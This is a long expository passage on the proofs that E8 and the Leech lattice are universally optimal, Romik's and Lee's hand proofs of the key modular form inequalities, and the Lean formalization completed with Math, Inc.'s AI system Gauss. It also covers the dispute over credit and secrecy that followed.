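Cohn and Kumar proved that the integers are universally optimal on the line. Before 2019 nobody had proved universal optimality for any configuration in a higher dimension, or even found the least-energy configuration there for a single inverse power. The hexagonal lattice is almost certainly universally optimal in the plane, but this remains a conjecture.

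In dimension 3 there is probably no universal optimum. With the potential e^(−πr²), the lattice used for stacking oranges seems to be the best lattice when there is at most one point per unit volume, and its dual seems to be best at higher densities. Very close to one point per unit volume, a mixture of large regions of each has slightly less energy than either lattice alone. At exactly one point per unit volume, the mixture's energy is about 0.0004 percent lower.

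Cohn and colleagues proved that E8 and the Leech lattice are universally optimal. If the energy is finite, every periodic configuration with equally low energy and the same number of points per unit volume is a copy of the lattice. It follows that among all lattices of volume 1 in dimension 8, E8 has the smallest theta series Σ e^(−πt|x|²) for every t > 0, as the Leech lattice does in dimension 24.

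### Reducing the proof to Gaussians

By a theorem of Bernstein, every completely monotonic function of squared distance is a mixture of Gaussians e^(−αr²) with non-negative weights, possibly plus a constant. For example,

1/rˢ = (1/Γ(s/2)) · ∫ α^(s/2−1) e^(−αr²) dα, with α running from 0 to ∞.

The energy for a mixture of Gaussians is the same mixture of their energies, so a lattice that has the least energy for every Gaussian also has the least energy for every mixture. To avoid convergence problems, the proof integrates from ε to 1/ε and then lets ε tend to zero.

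For a single potential p, Cohn and Kumar had adapted the linear programming bound to energy. Suppose a Schwartz function f satisfies f(x) ≤ p(|x|) for all x ≠ 0 and f̂(y) ≥ 0 for all y. For a lattice Λ of volume 1, Poisson summation then gives

Σ p(|x|) ≥ Σ f(x) = Σ f̂(y) − f(0) ≥ f̂(0) − f(0),

where the first two sums leave out x = 0 and the third runs over the whole dual lattice. The bound holds for every configuration with one point per unit volume. It usually falls short of the true minimum. In dimension 3 with p(r) = e^(−πr²), for example, the best known bound is about 3.6 percent below the lowest known energy.

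For the bound to equal the energy of E8, f must touch p at every vector length, and f̂ must have double roots there:

f(√(2k)) = p(√(2k)), f′(√(2k)) = p′(√(2k)), f̂(√(2k)) = f̂′(√(2k)) = 0.

These are exactly the data in the interpolation formula, so only one radial Schwartz function can work. The same is true for the Leech lattice. The remaining tasks are to construct the basis functions and check the two inequalities.

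### One generating function and one inequality

The construction combines all the basis functions into two generating functions. For z in the upper half-plane, let

F(z, x) = Σ aₖ(x) e^(2πikz) + 2πiz · Σ √(2k)·bₖ(x) e^(2πikz),

and let F̃ be the same expression with âₖ and b̂ₖ. If z = iα/π, then e^(2πikz) is the value of the Gaussian e^(−αr²) at r = √(2k), and 2πiz·√(2k)·e^(2πikz) is its slope. So F(iα/π, x) is the candidate function f for this Gaussian, and F̃(iα/π, x) is its transform.

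Applying the interpolation formula to the complex Gaussian e^(πi|x|²z) in dimension n = 8 or 24 gives

F(z, x) + z^(−n/2) · F̃(−1/z, x) = e^(πi|x|²z).

F and F̃ are each a function of period 1 plus z times another such function, so their second differences in z are zero:

F(z + 2, x) − 2F(z + 1, x) + F(z, x) = 0, and likewise for F̃.

Conversely, if two functions satisfy these three equations and suitable growth conditions, their coefficients provide the basis functions, and the first equation is the interpolation formula for complex Gaussians. Sums of complex Gaussians approximate every radial Schwartz function as closely as desired, so the formula holds for every radial Schwartz function.

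Cohn and colleagues solve the equations with the tools from the packing proofs. They write F̃ as

F̃(z, r) = 4 sin²(πr²/2) · ∫ K(z, it) e^(−πr²t) dt, with t running from 0 to ∞,

where K depends on two variables. Modular forms on Γ(2) and E2 turned out not to be enough for K. The authors also needed logarithms of λ = θ10⁴/θ00⁴ and of 1 − λ, which behave almost like modular forms under the basic substitutions.

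The two inequalities for f then reduce to one. Putting z = iα/π into the first equation gives

e^(−α|x|²) − F(iα/π, x) = (π/α)^(n/2) · F̃(iπ/α, x).

If F̃ is non-negative for every z on the imaginary axis, the right side shows that f never exceeds the Gaussian. It also follows that f̂ ≥ 0, because f̂ is a value of F̃.

In dimension 8 it is enough to prove that K is positive when both its variables lie on the imaginary axis. Dimension 24 again requires splitting off the growing part of the integral, as in the proof for the Leech lattice packing.

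This check was much harder than those in the packing proofs, which concern functions of one variable. As t grows, λ(it) falls from 1 to 0, so λ turns the two variables of K into coordinates x and y on a unit square. K has an explicit formula in these coordinates, but it becomes 0/0 on the two diagonals. Logarithms make the edges difficult too, and two edges and a diagonal meet at each corner. Cohn, Kumar, Miller, Radchenko and Viazovska proved positivity over the whole square by combining Taylor series with interval arithmetic, but they had no conceptual explanation for the positivity.

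### Sphere packing as a limit

Universal optimality implies that E8 gives the densest packing. Suppose a periodic configuration in dimension 8 had one point per unit volume and a shortest distance m greater than √2. With the potential e^(−αr²), its energy for large α would be at most a constant times e^(−αm²). The 240 shortest vectors of E8 contribute 240e^(−2α), which is larger when α is large enough. This would contradict universal optimality, so no such configuration exists. The same argument with 2 in place of √2 works for the Leech lattice.

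The magic function itself also appears in this limit. For large α, the term with b₁ dominates the series for F(iα/π, x), and

F(iα/π, x) ≈ −2√2·α·e^(−2α)·b₁(x) = 120α·e^(−2α) · (the magic function for E8).

Dividing the inequality F(iα/π, x) ≤ e^(−α|x|²) by 120α·e^(−2α) makes the right side tend to zero as α → ∞ whenever |x| > √2, so the magic function is zero or negative there. Dividing F̃(iα/π, x) ≥ 0 by the same factor shows that the transform of the magic function is never negative.

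### The Fields Medal

Viazovska received a Fields Medal on 5 July 2022. In the short version of its official citation, *The Fields Medal 2022* (2022), the International Mathematical Union honoured her for proving that E8 gives the densest packing of identical spheres in 8 dimensions, and for "further contributions to related extremal problems and interpolation problems in Fourier analysis".

The long version identifies these contributions as the proof for the Leech lattice with Cohn, Kumar, Miller and Radchenko, the interpolation formula on the line with Radchenko, and the energy theorem for both lattices with the same four co-authors. It also credits Viazovska with inventing a completely new method for producing magic functions from modular forms. Neither version mentions her 2013 work on spherical designs.

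## 2023 to 2026: proving the inequalities by hand

Viazovska used a computer for only one step of her proof, the inequalities A(t) < 0 and B(t) > 0. Her interval arithmetic proves them rigorously but doesn't explain why they hold. Romik (2023), in *On Viazovska's modular form inequalities*, set out to "simplify and demystify" this step with a proof that a person can check line by line. Lee (2024), in *Algebraic proof of modular form inequalities for optimal sphere packings*, points out two odd features of the inequality for B: it compares modular forms of different weights, and it contains the constant 36/π², although the q-series of φ₀ and ψS have rational coefficients. Numerical checks are also awkward to formalize, since a proof assistant would have to verify every interval computation and the coefficient formulas behind the error bounds.

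### The ratio F/G

Write H2 = θ10⁴ and H4 = θ01⁴, so that θ00⁴ = H2 + H4 by the Jacobi identity, and let

F = (E2·E4 − E6)² and G = H2³·(2H2² + 5H2·H4 + 5H4²).

Then φ₀ = F/Δ by definition. In the same notation, the earlier formula for ψI is

ψI = H4³·(2H4² + 5H2·H4 + 5H2²)/(2Δ).

Apart from signs and powers of z, the substitution z → −1/z exchanges H2 and H4, which gives ψS = −G/(2Δ). Since ψI(it) = −t²ψS(i/t), the two functions become

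A(t) = −(t²/Δ(i/t)) · [F(i/t) + (18/π²)·G(i/t)],

B(t) = (t²/Δ(i/t)) · [(18/π²)·G(i/t) − F(i/t)].

On the imaginary axis Δ, F and G are positive, for the same reasons as φ₀ and ψI, so the inequality for A is again immediate. As t runs over all positive numbers, so does 1/t, and the inequality for B becomes

F(it)/G(it) < 18/π² ≈ 1.824 for all t > 0.

At t = 1 the ratio equals φ₀(i)/(2ψI(i)). With the values already found for B(1), this is 1082.4/1102.4 ≈ 0.982, well below the bound of 1.824. The ratio is only 0.047 at t = 2, but it is 1.817 at t = ½, within half a percent of the bound, so small values of t need the most care.

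### Romik's proof

Romik treats t ≥ 1 and t ≤ 1 separately, and the first case is short. Multiply the inequality by π²/18, so that it compares

(π²/18)·F(it) = 28800π²e^(−4πt) + 1036800π²e^(−6πt) + …

with

G(it) = 20480e^(−3πt) + 2015232e^(−5πt) + …

Neither series has a negative coefficient. For F = 9(D E4)², this follows because D E4 has positive coefficients. For G, let γ = H2²·θ00¹² + H2³·θ00⁸, which has no negative coefficients. A short calculation gives G(z) = γ(z) − γ(z + 1). Shifting z by 1 changes the sign of the terms with odd powers of q^(1/2), so the subtraction doubles those terms and cancels the others.

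Multiplying both series by e^(3πt) makes the first a sum of decreasing exponentials, so for t ≥ 1 it is at most its value at t = 1, which is about 13,130. The second is then always at least its constant term, 20,480. This proves the inequality for t ≥ 1.

For t ≤ 1, replace t by 1/t and divide by t¹⁰. We then have to show that U(t) < V(t) for t ≥ 1, where

U(t) = (π²/18)·t⁻¹⁰·F(i/t) = 2 − (480πt − 960)e^(−2πt) + …,

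V(t) = t⁻¹⁰·G(i/t) = 2 + 240e^(−2πt) − 10240e^(−3πt) + 134640e^(−4πt) − …

Both functions tend to 2, so the leading terms cannot decide the matter. Romik subtracts each function from 2, multiplies by e^(2πt), and proves that for t ≥ 1

(2 − V(t))·e^(2πt) ≤ 288 and (2 − U(t))·e^(2πt) ≥ 468.

The bound for V relies on the alternating signs in its series. Slipper had deduced this pattern from the theta series of a 20-dimensional lattice, and Romik proves it directly. With X = θ10⁴ and Y = θ00⁴ + θ01⁴, changing the sign of every odd power of e^(−πt) turns the series into that of

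(6X⁵ + 15X⁴Y + 10X³Y² + Y⁵)/16.

X and Y have no negative coefficients, so this polynomial has none either. It follows that

(2 − V(t))·e^(2πt) = −240 + 10240e^(−πt) − 134640e^(−2πt) + …,

where the signs continue to alternate. Dropping all the negative terms except −240 can only increase the sum. What remains decreases with t, and its value at t = 1 is about 287.02.

Romik splits (2 − U(t))·e^(2πt) into three parts. Two of them increase for t ≥ 1 and together equal about 468.39 at t = 1, and the third is never negative.

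The values at t = 1 come from exact formulas such as E4(i) = 3Γ(1/4)⁸/(64π⁶), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial beyond whole numbers. That leaves only a few expressions in π, e^π and Γ(1/4) ≈ 3.62561 to evaluate. Still, the proof depends on comparing numerical values such as 288 and 468, and it does not explain the constant 18/π².

### Where 18/π² comes from

Lee took up the problem after a talk by Romik at Berkeley. The three values of F/G above suggest an approach, because the ratio seems to decrease as t grows. If it always does, it stays below its limit as t → 0, which is exactly 18/π².

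The limit follows from the rules for z → −1/z, which give

F(i/t) = t¹²·(E2·E4 − E6 − (6/(πt))·E4)²,

G(i/t) = t¹⁰·H4³·(2H4² + 5H2·H4 + 5H2²),

with all the functions on the right evaluated at it. As t → ∞, E2·E4 − E6 and H2 decay exponentially, while E4 and H4 tend to 1. So F(i/t) behaves like (36/π²)t¹⁰ and G(i/t) like 2t¹⁰, and their ratio tends to 18/π². The π² comes from squaring the correction term of E2. This also means that no smaller constant would work.

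It remains to show that F/G decreases. On the imaginary axis, differentiating with respect to t is the same as applying −2πD. By the quotient rule, F/G therefore decreases if

L = DF·G − F·DG

is positive there. Both terms of L have weight 24, so this inequality no longer mixes different weights.

### Passing positivity through a differential equation

Lee proves that L is positive with the Serre derivative

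∂ₖf = Df − (k/12)·E2·f,

the combination that turns a modular form of weight k into one of weight k + 2. It obeys the product rule if the indices add up: the Serre derivative of fg with index k + m is ∂ₖf·g + f·∂ₘg.

The Serre derivative is useful here because of a simple lemma. Suppose that ∂ₖf is positive on the whole imaginary axis and that f(it) is positive for large t. Then f(it) is positive for every t > 0. To prove this, recall that DΔ = E2·Δ, which gives

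D(f/Δ^(k/12)) = ∂ₖf/Δ^(k/12).

The right side is positive, so f/Δ^(k/12) decreases as t grows. The quotient is positive for large t and therefore also for all smaller t. Since Δ is positive, f is positive too. The converse fails for ordinary derivatives, since Δ is positive on the whole axis but DΔ = E2·Δ changes sign.

To apply the lemma to L, first replace D by ∂₁₀ in its definition. This changes nothing, because the two terms with E2 cancel. Now take the Serre derivative with index 22. By the product rule,

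∂₂₂L = (∂₁₂∂₁₀F)·G − F·(∂₁₂∂₁₀G).

F and G satisfy nearly the same differential equation:

∂₁₂∂₁₀F = (5/6)·E4·F + 7200Δ·(−D E2),

∂₁₂∂₁₀G = (5/6)·E4·G − 640Δ·H2.

The first equation comes from Ramanujan's identities for D E2, D E4 and D E6. Put P = E2·E4 − E6 and R = E4² − E2·E6. The identities give ∂₅P = (5/12)R and ∂₇R = (7/12)E4·P. Since F = P²,

∂₁₀F = 2P·∂₅P = (5/6)PR,

∂₁₂∂₁₀F = (25/72)R² + (35/72)E4·P².

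Subtracting (5/6)E4·F leaves (25/72)(R² − E4·P²). Multiplying out gives

R² − E4·P² = (E4³ − E6²)(E4 − E2²) = 1728Δ · (−12 D E2),

and (25/72) · 1728 · 12 = 7200. The equation for G follows in the same way from the Serre derivatives of the theta functions, ∂₂H2 = (H2² + 2H2·H4)/6 and ∂₂H4 = −(2H2·H4 + H4²)/6.

When we insert both equations into ∂₂₂L, the terms with E4 cancel and leave

∂₂₂L = Δ·(7200·(−D E2)·G + 640·H2·F).

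Every factor is positive on the imaginary axis, including −D E2 = 24q + 144q² + …. The lemma also requires L to be positive for large t. The series for F starts with q² and the series for G with q^(3/2), so DF/F tends to 2 and DG/G to 3/2. L/(FG) therefore tends to ½, so L is positive for large t. By the lemma, L is positive everywhere, so F/G decreases and stays below 18/π².

This proof involves no decimal approximations. Its main calculations are polynomial identities in E2 and either E4 and E6 or H2 and H4. Lee's program checks them in a few seconds, and an appendix derives them by hand. The appendix also shows directly that L is positive, by factoring it:

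L = (15/2)·H2³·(H2 + H4)²·H4²·(E2·E4 − E6)·(E4 − ½E2·(H2 + 2H4)).

Only the last factor needs an argument. It equals

¾H2² + ¼(H2 + 2H4)(H2 + 2H4 − 2E2),

where H2 + 2H4 and the last bracket have no negative coefficients.

*Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, which Viazovska co-wrote, adopts Lee's proof in its plan for the Lean version and describes this as the most notable departure from her original argument. Sphere Packing in Lean's *Proof of Theorem 5.3* sets out the steps but reverses the inequality sign in the condition on F and G for B.

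### The three inequalities in dimension 24

Lee's 2024 paper also replaces the calculations that use Sturm's theorem in the proof for the Leech lattice. Let F₂₄ = −Δ²φ and G₂₄ = −Δ²ψS, where φ and ψS are the functions for dimension 24. The first two inequalities become F₂₄ > 0 and F₂₄/G₂₄ < 432/π² on the imaginary axis.

To prove the first, Lee uses the lemma and two auxiliary forms,

X₆ = (E2·E4 − E6)/720 = q + 18q² + …,

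X₁₂ = (5E4³ + 7E6² − 12E2·E4·E6)/3991680 = q² + 56q³ + …

These are examples of what Kaneko and Koike call extremal quasimodular forms. Among all forms of the same weight and depth, their q-series start with the highest possible power. Kaneko and Koike conjectured that extremal forms of depth up to 4 have only positive coefficients, and Lee proves this for depth 1. For X₁₂ the proof is short. Ramanujan's identities give

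D X₁₂ = 2·X₆·X₈, where X₈ = (E4² − E2·E6)/1008.

X₆ and X₈ are D E4/240 and −D E6/504, so they have positive coefficients. Therefore D X₁₂ has positive coefficients, and so does X₁₂.

The inequality F₂₄ > 0 now follows from

∂₁₄F₂₄ = 6706022400·X₆·X₁₂,

because the right side is positive and the series for F₂₄ starts with the positive term 3657830400q³.

The proof of the second inequality follows the pattern of dimension 8. The ratio F₂₄/G₂₄ tends to (36/π²)·(49 − 25)/2 = 432/π² ≈ 43.8 as t → 0, where 49 and 25 are coefficients in φ. At t = 1 it is about 20.1. To show that the ratio decreases, Lee uses two differential equations that have the same E4 term, this time with the factor 14/9. Only the equation for F₂₄ has an additional term, which is positive.

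The third inequality, B(t) > T(t) for t ≥ 1, is harder because

T(t) = (1/39)·e^(2πt)·(t − 10/(3π))

is not built from modular forms. Up to t = 10/(3π) ≈ 1.06, T is not positive, so the second inequality is enough. Beyond that, Lee replaces e^(2πt) by 1/Δ(it), which is larger by the product formula for Δ. After swapping t and 1/t and dividing by a positive factor, the two sides of the new inequality differ by a function that tends to 0 as t → 0. Lee shows that this difference increases throughout the range 0 < t < 3π/10, so it is positive there.

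The lemma still works when the functions contain powers of t, but the argument ends with several estimates of divisor sums and also uses the bound π < 10/3. Lee derives this bound without a calculator from the area of a regular octagon drawn around a unit circle, which is 8(√2 − 1) ≈ 3.314. Lee would like a proof of the third inequality that compares only terms of equal weight, as the proofs of the other two do.

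### Multiplying by a power of t

Proving universal optimality requires harder inequalities that combine quasimodular forms with powers of t. In *Inequalities involving polynomials and quasimodular forms* (February 2026), Lee studied when a function of the form tᵐX(it) decreases for all t > 0.

Suppose that X and DX are positive on the imaginary axis. Differentiating shows that tᵐX(it) decreases exactly where

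X(it)/DX(it) < 2πt/m.

The right side is a straight line through the origin. If this line is tangent to the left side at t = 0, it is enough that the gap between them grows with t. That happens when

(m + 1)(DX)² − m·X·D²X > 0.

For X₁₂ and m = 11, the line is tangent and the expression equals

12(D X₁₂)² − 11·X₁₂·D²X₁₂ = Δ·F₂₄/914457600.

Lee had already shown that F₂₄, the form from the packing proof, is positive, so t¹¹X₁₂(it) decreases. Lee shows that this is equivalent to the simplest non-trivial inequality on the list that Cohn and colleagues needed for the universal optimality of the Leech lattice. Lee leaves simpler proofs of the others for future work, so universal optimality still depends on interval arithmetic.

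The same idea gives a second proof of F₂₄/G₂₄ < 432/π². If tᵐX(it) decreases, comparing its values at t and 2t shows that X(z) − 2ᵐX(2z) is positive on the imaginary axis. Lee applies this to extremal forms of depth 2 and weights 8, 10 and 12, with m = 7, 9 and 11. After removing obviously positive factors from DF₂₄·G₂₄ − F₂₄·DG₂₄, Lee writes the remaining factor as a sum of six products of positive forms, each with a positive coefficient.

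The paper also proves that t⁸·E4(it)·X₆(it) decreases. The AI systems ChatGPT 5.2 Pro (OpenAI) and AxiomProver (AxiomMath) found the proof of the key inequality, and AxiomProver also verified it in Lean. The two results about the Leech lattice do not depend on it.

Lee's Berkeley doctoral thesis, *Positive Quasimodular Forms and Linear Programming Bounds* (2026), brings these proofs together and applies the theory to the sign uncertainty principle of Bourgain, Clozel and Kahane. Under certain conditions at the origin, this principle limits how close to the origin a function and its Fourier transform can both last change sign. Lee improves the known upper bounds for this distance in certain dimensions up to 36,000 by proving that certain Fourier eigenfunctions built from quasimodular forms are never negative.

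## 2024 to 2026: the proofs in Lean and the part done by Gauss

Lee's proof was soon used in a larger project. In early 2024 Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, an exchange student at her university, EPFL in Lausanne, had begun to rewrite her proof for dimension 8 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. In February 2026 the project and the company Math, Inc. announced a complete version. The company's AI system, Gauss, had taken five days to supply everything that was still missing, and it then completed a Lean proof for the Leech lattice.

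### What a formal proof certifies

A formal proof derives a theorem from axioms by fixed logical rules and includes every step, even those a published proof leaves for an expert to fill in. A program called a proof assistant checks each step. In Lean, a small core program called the kernel does the checking. If the kernel accepts a proof, the statement in the code follows from the axioms.

The kernel doesn't check whether that statement is the one mathematicians have in mind. In *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, DeDeo and Duede (2026) recall an early attempt to formalize the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about prime numbers, in the proof assistant Isabelle. No number satisfied its definition of "prime", so the proof was valid but established nothing about actual primes. The usual safeguard is to test definitions on many examples. Hariharan told them that such tests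 are not foolproof but, together with careful design, usually catch the bugs.

A formal proof of a theorem also does not necessarily show that the published proof is correct. DeDeo and Duede give a flawed version of Euclid's argument that there is no largest prime. It multiplies all the numbers up to N, adds 1, and wrongly concludes that the result is prime (for N = 4 it is 25). Someone can still prove the theorem in Lean by a correct argument, but that proof does not support the flawed one. To confirm a particular proof, someone has to compare its steps with those in the code.

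Sphere packing already had a famous formal proof, that of the Kepler conjecture. In *Formalizing the sphere packing problem*, a 2026 talk, Viazovska recalls that Hales decided to formalize his proof because referees could not finish reviewing it for years. His team announced the finished formal proof on 10 August 2014, after a decade of work, according to *Formal proof completed for Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing* (2014). According to the seminar paper *The Kepler Conjecture*, the team used Isabelle/HOL for a large classification of graphs because HOL Light lacked a feature it needed, and HOL Zero for a second check of the main statement. None of this is in Lean, and Morrison, in *Kepler conjecture (optimal sphere packing in ℝ³)*, sets the theorem as a challenge problem for Lean.

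Hales's formal proof removed real doubt about whether his original proof of the Kepler conjecture was correct. Experts had accepted Viazovska's proof within days, so her project to formalize it aimed instead for a readable proof that others could maintain and reuse, and for additions to Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean.

### The blueprint and the people

According to its maintainers' account in the Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project*, the project grew out of a lecture on Lean that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gave at EPFL on 29 November 2023. Buzzard introduced Hariharan to Viazovska at the reception afterwards, and she and Hariharan began meeting in late February 2024. Viazovska wrote the first version of a blueprint, a detailed proof in ordinary mathematical language that links each definition and lemma to its Lean counterpart.

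A blueprint splits the work into small tasks. Lean accepts the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so contributors can use a lemma before anyone has proved it. The whole proof is complete when no "sorry" remains.

The formal version is split into far more parts than the original. DeDeo and Duede count 12 theorems and propositions, 65 numbered formulas and perhaps twenty definitions in Viazovska's paper. Shortly before Gauss finished, the human-written code had about 1,362 declarations (named definitions or statements).

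Chris Birkbeck, Seewoo Lee and Gareth Ma joined the project in 2024. Bhavik Mehta supervised Hariharan's master's thesis on the magic function. The code stayed private until 13 June 2025, partly to protect the thesis work. Volunteers then joined, and from October they met weekly.

AI systems were used well before the final step. Contributors used Aristotle, from the company Harmonic. Hariharan used three general-purpose models to prove that periodic packings come arbitrarily close to the best density. In November 2025 Math, Inc. showed the team that Gauss had filled 30 gaps, including a contour integral that had delayed the team for months. The company contributed some of these results and then stopped writing.

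### The statement of the main theorem

In Lean, the theorem is a single line, which *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* prints as

`theorem SpherePacking.MainTheorem : SpherePackingConstant 8 = E8Packing.density`

followed by the proof. Its meaning depends on a few definitions, all of which people wrote before Gauss began:

- A sphere packing in dimension d consists of a set of centres, a positive number called the separation, and a proof that any two centres are at least that far apart. The balls have half the separation as their radius.
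- The density and the sphere packing constant have their usual definitions, as a limit superior and as a supremum over all packings in dimension d.
- The E8 packing has the points of E8 as centres, given by their coordinates, and separation √2.

The theorem therefore covers every packing of equal balls in dimension 8, however irregular. The constant can't be smaller than the density of E8, because E8 is one of the packings over which the supremum is taken. The hard part is proving that the constant can't be larger.

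The Lean theorem states that no packing is denser than E8, but it leaves open whether a different periodic packing could be equally dense. Proving uniqueness in Lean would require formalizing the 2003 argument of Cohn and Elkies, the fact that beyond √2 the function g is zero only at the lengths of E8 vectors, and the theorem that E8 is the only even unimodular lattice in dimension 8. The right side of the Lean statement equals π⁴/384, though that number does not appear in it.

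The statement mentions neither modular forms nor the magic function, so a mistake in their definitions could make the proof fail but couldn't make Lean accept a false bound on density. A reader who trusts Lean and Mathlib therefore only has to check the short list above.

### Paths made of straight lines

Mathlib had Cauchy's theorem for rectangles but lacked the machinery for general paths. Hariharan and colleagues therefore built a and b from straight segments. Each function is a sum of six integrals, along the paths

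- from −1 up to −1 + i, then across to i,
- from 1 up to 1 + i, then across to i,
- from 0 up to i,
- from i up to i∞.

The proof has to deform these paths twice. The first deformation connects the six integrals with the formula that contains the sine factor, where the paths run straight up from −1, 0 and 1. The two sets of paths differ by the boundaries of two strips of width 1 that start at height 1 and have no upper end. One can cut each strip off at height T, apply Cauchy's theorem for rectangles, and let T grow, because for r > √2 the integral along the top edge tends to zero. The team proved this version of the theorem for unbounded rectangles. A group led by Tito Sacchi, a student from Pavia, worked on the sine formula at a workshop in Bologna in December 2025, and the resulting code proves the formula for the function a.

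The paper also states the sine formula at r = √2, where the integral diverges. The formula still holds in Lean, which assigns the value 0 to an integral that does not converge, because the sine factor and a(√2) are both 0.

The second deformation belongs to the proof that a and b are eigenfunctions, and it was much more awkward. The Fourier transform replaces z by w = −1/z, which turns straight lines into circles. The points −1 + is, with s between 0 and 1, become

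w = 1/(1 − is),

which trace a quarter circle from 1 to (1 + i)/2. The horizontal segment that follows becomes another quarter circle, from there to i. To recognize the result as the integral from 1 to i, we have to move these two arcs onto the straight path through 1 + i. The region between them has two curved sides, so the theorem for rectangles does not apply.

The region also touches the real line at the point 1, where the integrand is undefined. The weight on this path contains φ₀(−1/(w − 1)), and on the first arc

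−1/(w − 1) = 1 + i/s.

As s tends to 0, this point moves straight up and φ₀ tends to 0, so the integrand also tends to 0 at the endpoint. This limit depends on the direction of approach, because along a circle tangent to the real line at 1, the imaginary part of −1/(w − 1) is constant and φ₀ does not tend to 0.

Before Gauss's final run, the team had no formal proof that â = a or b̂ = −b. Gauss proved both. To deform the integration path, it used the Poincaré lemma, which here provides an antiderivative on a wedge-shaped region, so the integral depends only on the path's endpoints. The proof covers only these shapes, and the team would like a more general version.

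### Modular forms without the usual proofs

Mathlib already defined the Eisenstein series and theta functions, but it lacked the formula for the dimension of a space of modular forms, which is needed to prove identities by comparing coefficients. The usual proof of the formula integrates along an arc of a circle, which ran into the same gap in Mathlib. Birkbeck and David Loeffler proved key ingredients for a different proof, whose details the team plans to publish separately. With this formula in place, identities such as Δ = (E4³ − E6²)/1728 follow from comparing a few coefficients.

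The team also had to construct E2 and Δ, and E2 is now part of Mathlib. It then proved Ramanujan's identities and the corresponding rules for the derivatives of the theta functions, because Lee's proof of the inequalities relies on them. The Jacobi identity followed as a by-product.

Small details also take work in Lean. Lee's inequalities concern F(it) for t > 0, but a Lean function of a real variable needs a value for every real number, so the code sets the function to 0 when t ≤ 0. The team also wrote a tactic, a small program that produces proof steps, to simplify complex numbers to the form a + bi.

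The work divided roughly as follows.

| Part of the proof | Main contributors | State before Gauss's final run |
|---|---|---|
| Packings and their density | Ma, with the rest of the team | done |
| Dimension formula, E2 and Δ | Birkbeck, with Loeffler | done for the full modular group |
| Inequalities for A and B | Lee | identities done, inequalities unfinished |
| Definitions of a and b | Hariharan and Mehta | done |
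| Sine formula for a | Sacchi and the Bologna group | in progress |
| Fourier transforms of a and b | Gauss | no formal proof |
| Poisson summation in n dimensions | Gauss | unfinished |

Poisson summation is on the list because Mathlib had it only in one dimension, while the linear programming bound needs it in every dimension.

### Five days in dimension 8

On the evening of 29 January 2026, Jesse Han, the chief executive of Math, Inc., emailed Hariharan to suggest coffee in Pittsburgh, where Hariharan was by then a doctoral student. The next morning, Han asked for help with dimension 24. Hariharan suggested finishing dimension 8 first, and Han replied that Gauss had already finished it.

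The maintainers checked the code over the following weeks and confirmed that Gauss had not changed any definitions and that the proof used only Lean's standard axioms. They also looked for tricks that might make the checker accept an invalid proof. David Renshaw, an engineer at the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics, ran the code through a separate checking program. The joint announcement followed on 23 February.

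That day, Hariharan (2026) invited questions in a public thread titled *Discussion for Autoformalization*. Auguste Poiroux, who works for Math, Inc. and is a doctoral student at EPFL, replied that during the run people had asked Gauss to move the code to a newer version of Lean, split it into modules and correct the tactic for complex numbers. He said they had given it no mathematical hints and had left the blueprint unchanged. Poiroux resolved the conflicts with the latest version of the project's code by hand. He named the version Gauss had started from but would not share the intermediate history, so outsiders can compare only the start and the result.

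Gauss started with the blueprint and about 20,000 lines of human-written Lean, including all the key definitions. When Buzzard asked whether Gauss had needed new definitions, Birkbeck had another AI system list them. It found 161, and the ones Birkbeck looked at were mostly minor, such as a name for the right half of the complex plane. The five days were therefore the time Gauss took to fill in proofs within a plan that people had spent two years preparing.

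It is less clear which proof of the inequalities the finished code contains. The blueprint gives Lee's, but Viazovska said in her talk that Gauss seemed to have certified her original, more computational one. The team reports in its paper only that the comparison between Gauss's code and the blueprint is still under way. The theorem is proved either way, but until the comparison is finished, the Lean code can't be taken as confirmation of every step of the 2016 proof.

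### Dimension 24 and the line counts

For the Leech lattice there was no blueprint, and no person broke the argument into steps for Gauss. Poiroux told Scientific American, in *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*, that Gauss received only the paper and turned it into about 120,000 lines of Lean. But Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* says that Gauss also searched the literature by itself when necessary, and the proof builds on the code for dimension 8.

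Math, Inc. says this took two weeks, but Jared Lichtman, who works there, gave the time as "the subsequent week" in the abstract of a talk, *Scaling up autoformalization* (Lichtman 2026). The two-week figure fits the company's statement that the whole effort took three weeks.

Most of the published line counts are roughly consistent. In dimension 8, Gauss expanded the code from about 20,000 lines to 80,000, and a clean-up pass reduced it to 60,000. Math, Inc. says that dimension 24 raised the total from 70,000 lines to about 200,000. The increase of about 130,000 is close to Poiroux's 120,000, and the starting figure of 70,000 lies between the dimension 8 counts before and after the clean-up. But EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026) gives more than 200,000 lines for dimension 24 alone, which is probably the total for both dimensions.

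Math, Inc. also says that Gauss's code peaked at 500,000 lines before Gauss shortened it. By the team's account, dimension 8 never exceeded 80,000 lines, so most of the code at the peak was presumably for dimension 24. Line counts are a poor measure of a proof's difficulty, since Gauss removed more than half of the peak code and the remaining code still proved the theorem.

Cohn and colleagues claim in their abstract that the Leech lattice is optimal and that it is the only optimal periodic packing. Math, Inc. describes its result in dimensions 8 and 24 as a proof of the greatest density and does not mention uniqueness.

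### Secrecy, credit and purpose

The team had invited AI companies to take part, so its complaint was about Math, Inc.'s conduct. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Avigad (2026) writes that the company had worked with the project in November and then "suddenly went dark". Avigad is Hariharan's doctoral adviser and directs the institute where Renshaw works, so he was close to the dispute. He uses Matt Ballard's phrase "drive-by proving" to describe a company applying computing power to someone else's project to get a spectacular result.

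Gauss's contribution also had personal drawbacks for the team. Hariharan told Scientific American that the team had set aside part of the formalization for a student's undergraduate thesis. Most of the people involved were early in their careers, and they feared that the public would credit the result to AI alone.

Poiroux replied that Math, Inc. was a very small team that couldn't improve Gauss and work on the project at the same time, so it concentrated on Gauss. He said the company then used dimension 8 as a test and was surprised when Gauss produced a complete proof. He conceded that in its excitement the company had not fully considered the consequences, and that its silence could look deliberate to outsiders. His reply explains the silence in November better than it explains the decision to run the test without telling anyone. The company did agree on the wording of the announcements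 with the team, and Poiroux is a co-author of the team's paper.

Avigad's deeper objection is about the purpose of the work. He calls the formalization on its own "close to worthless", because nobody doubted Viazovska's result. He says the participants wanted to revisit the proof, understand it better and build libraries for later projects. If the world considered the project finished, nobody would have much reason to do the rest of this work.

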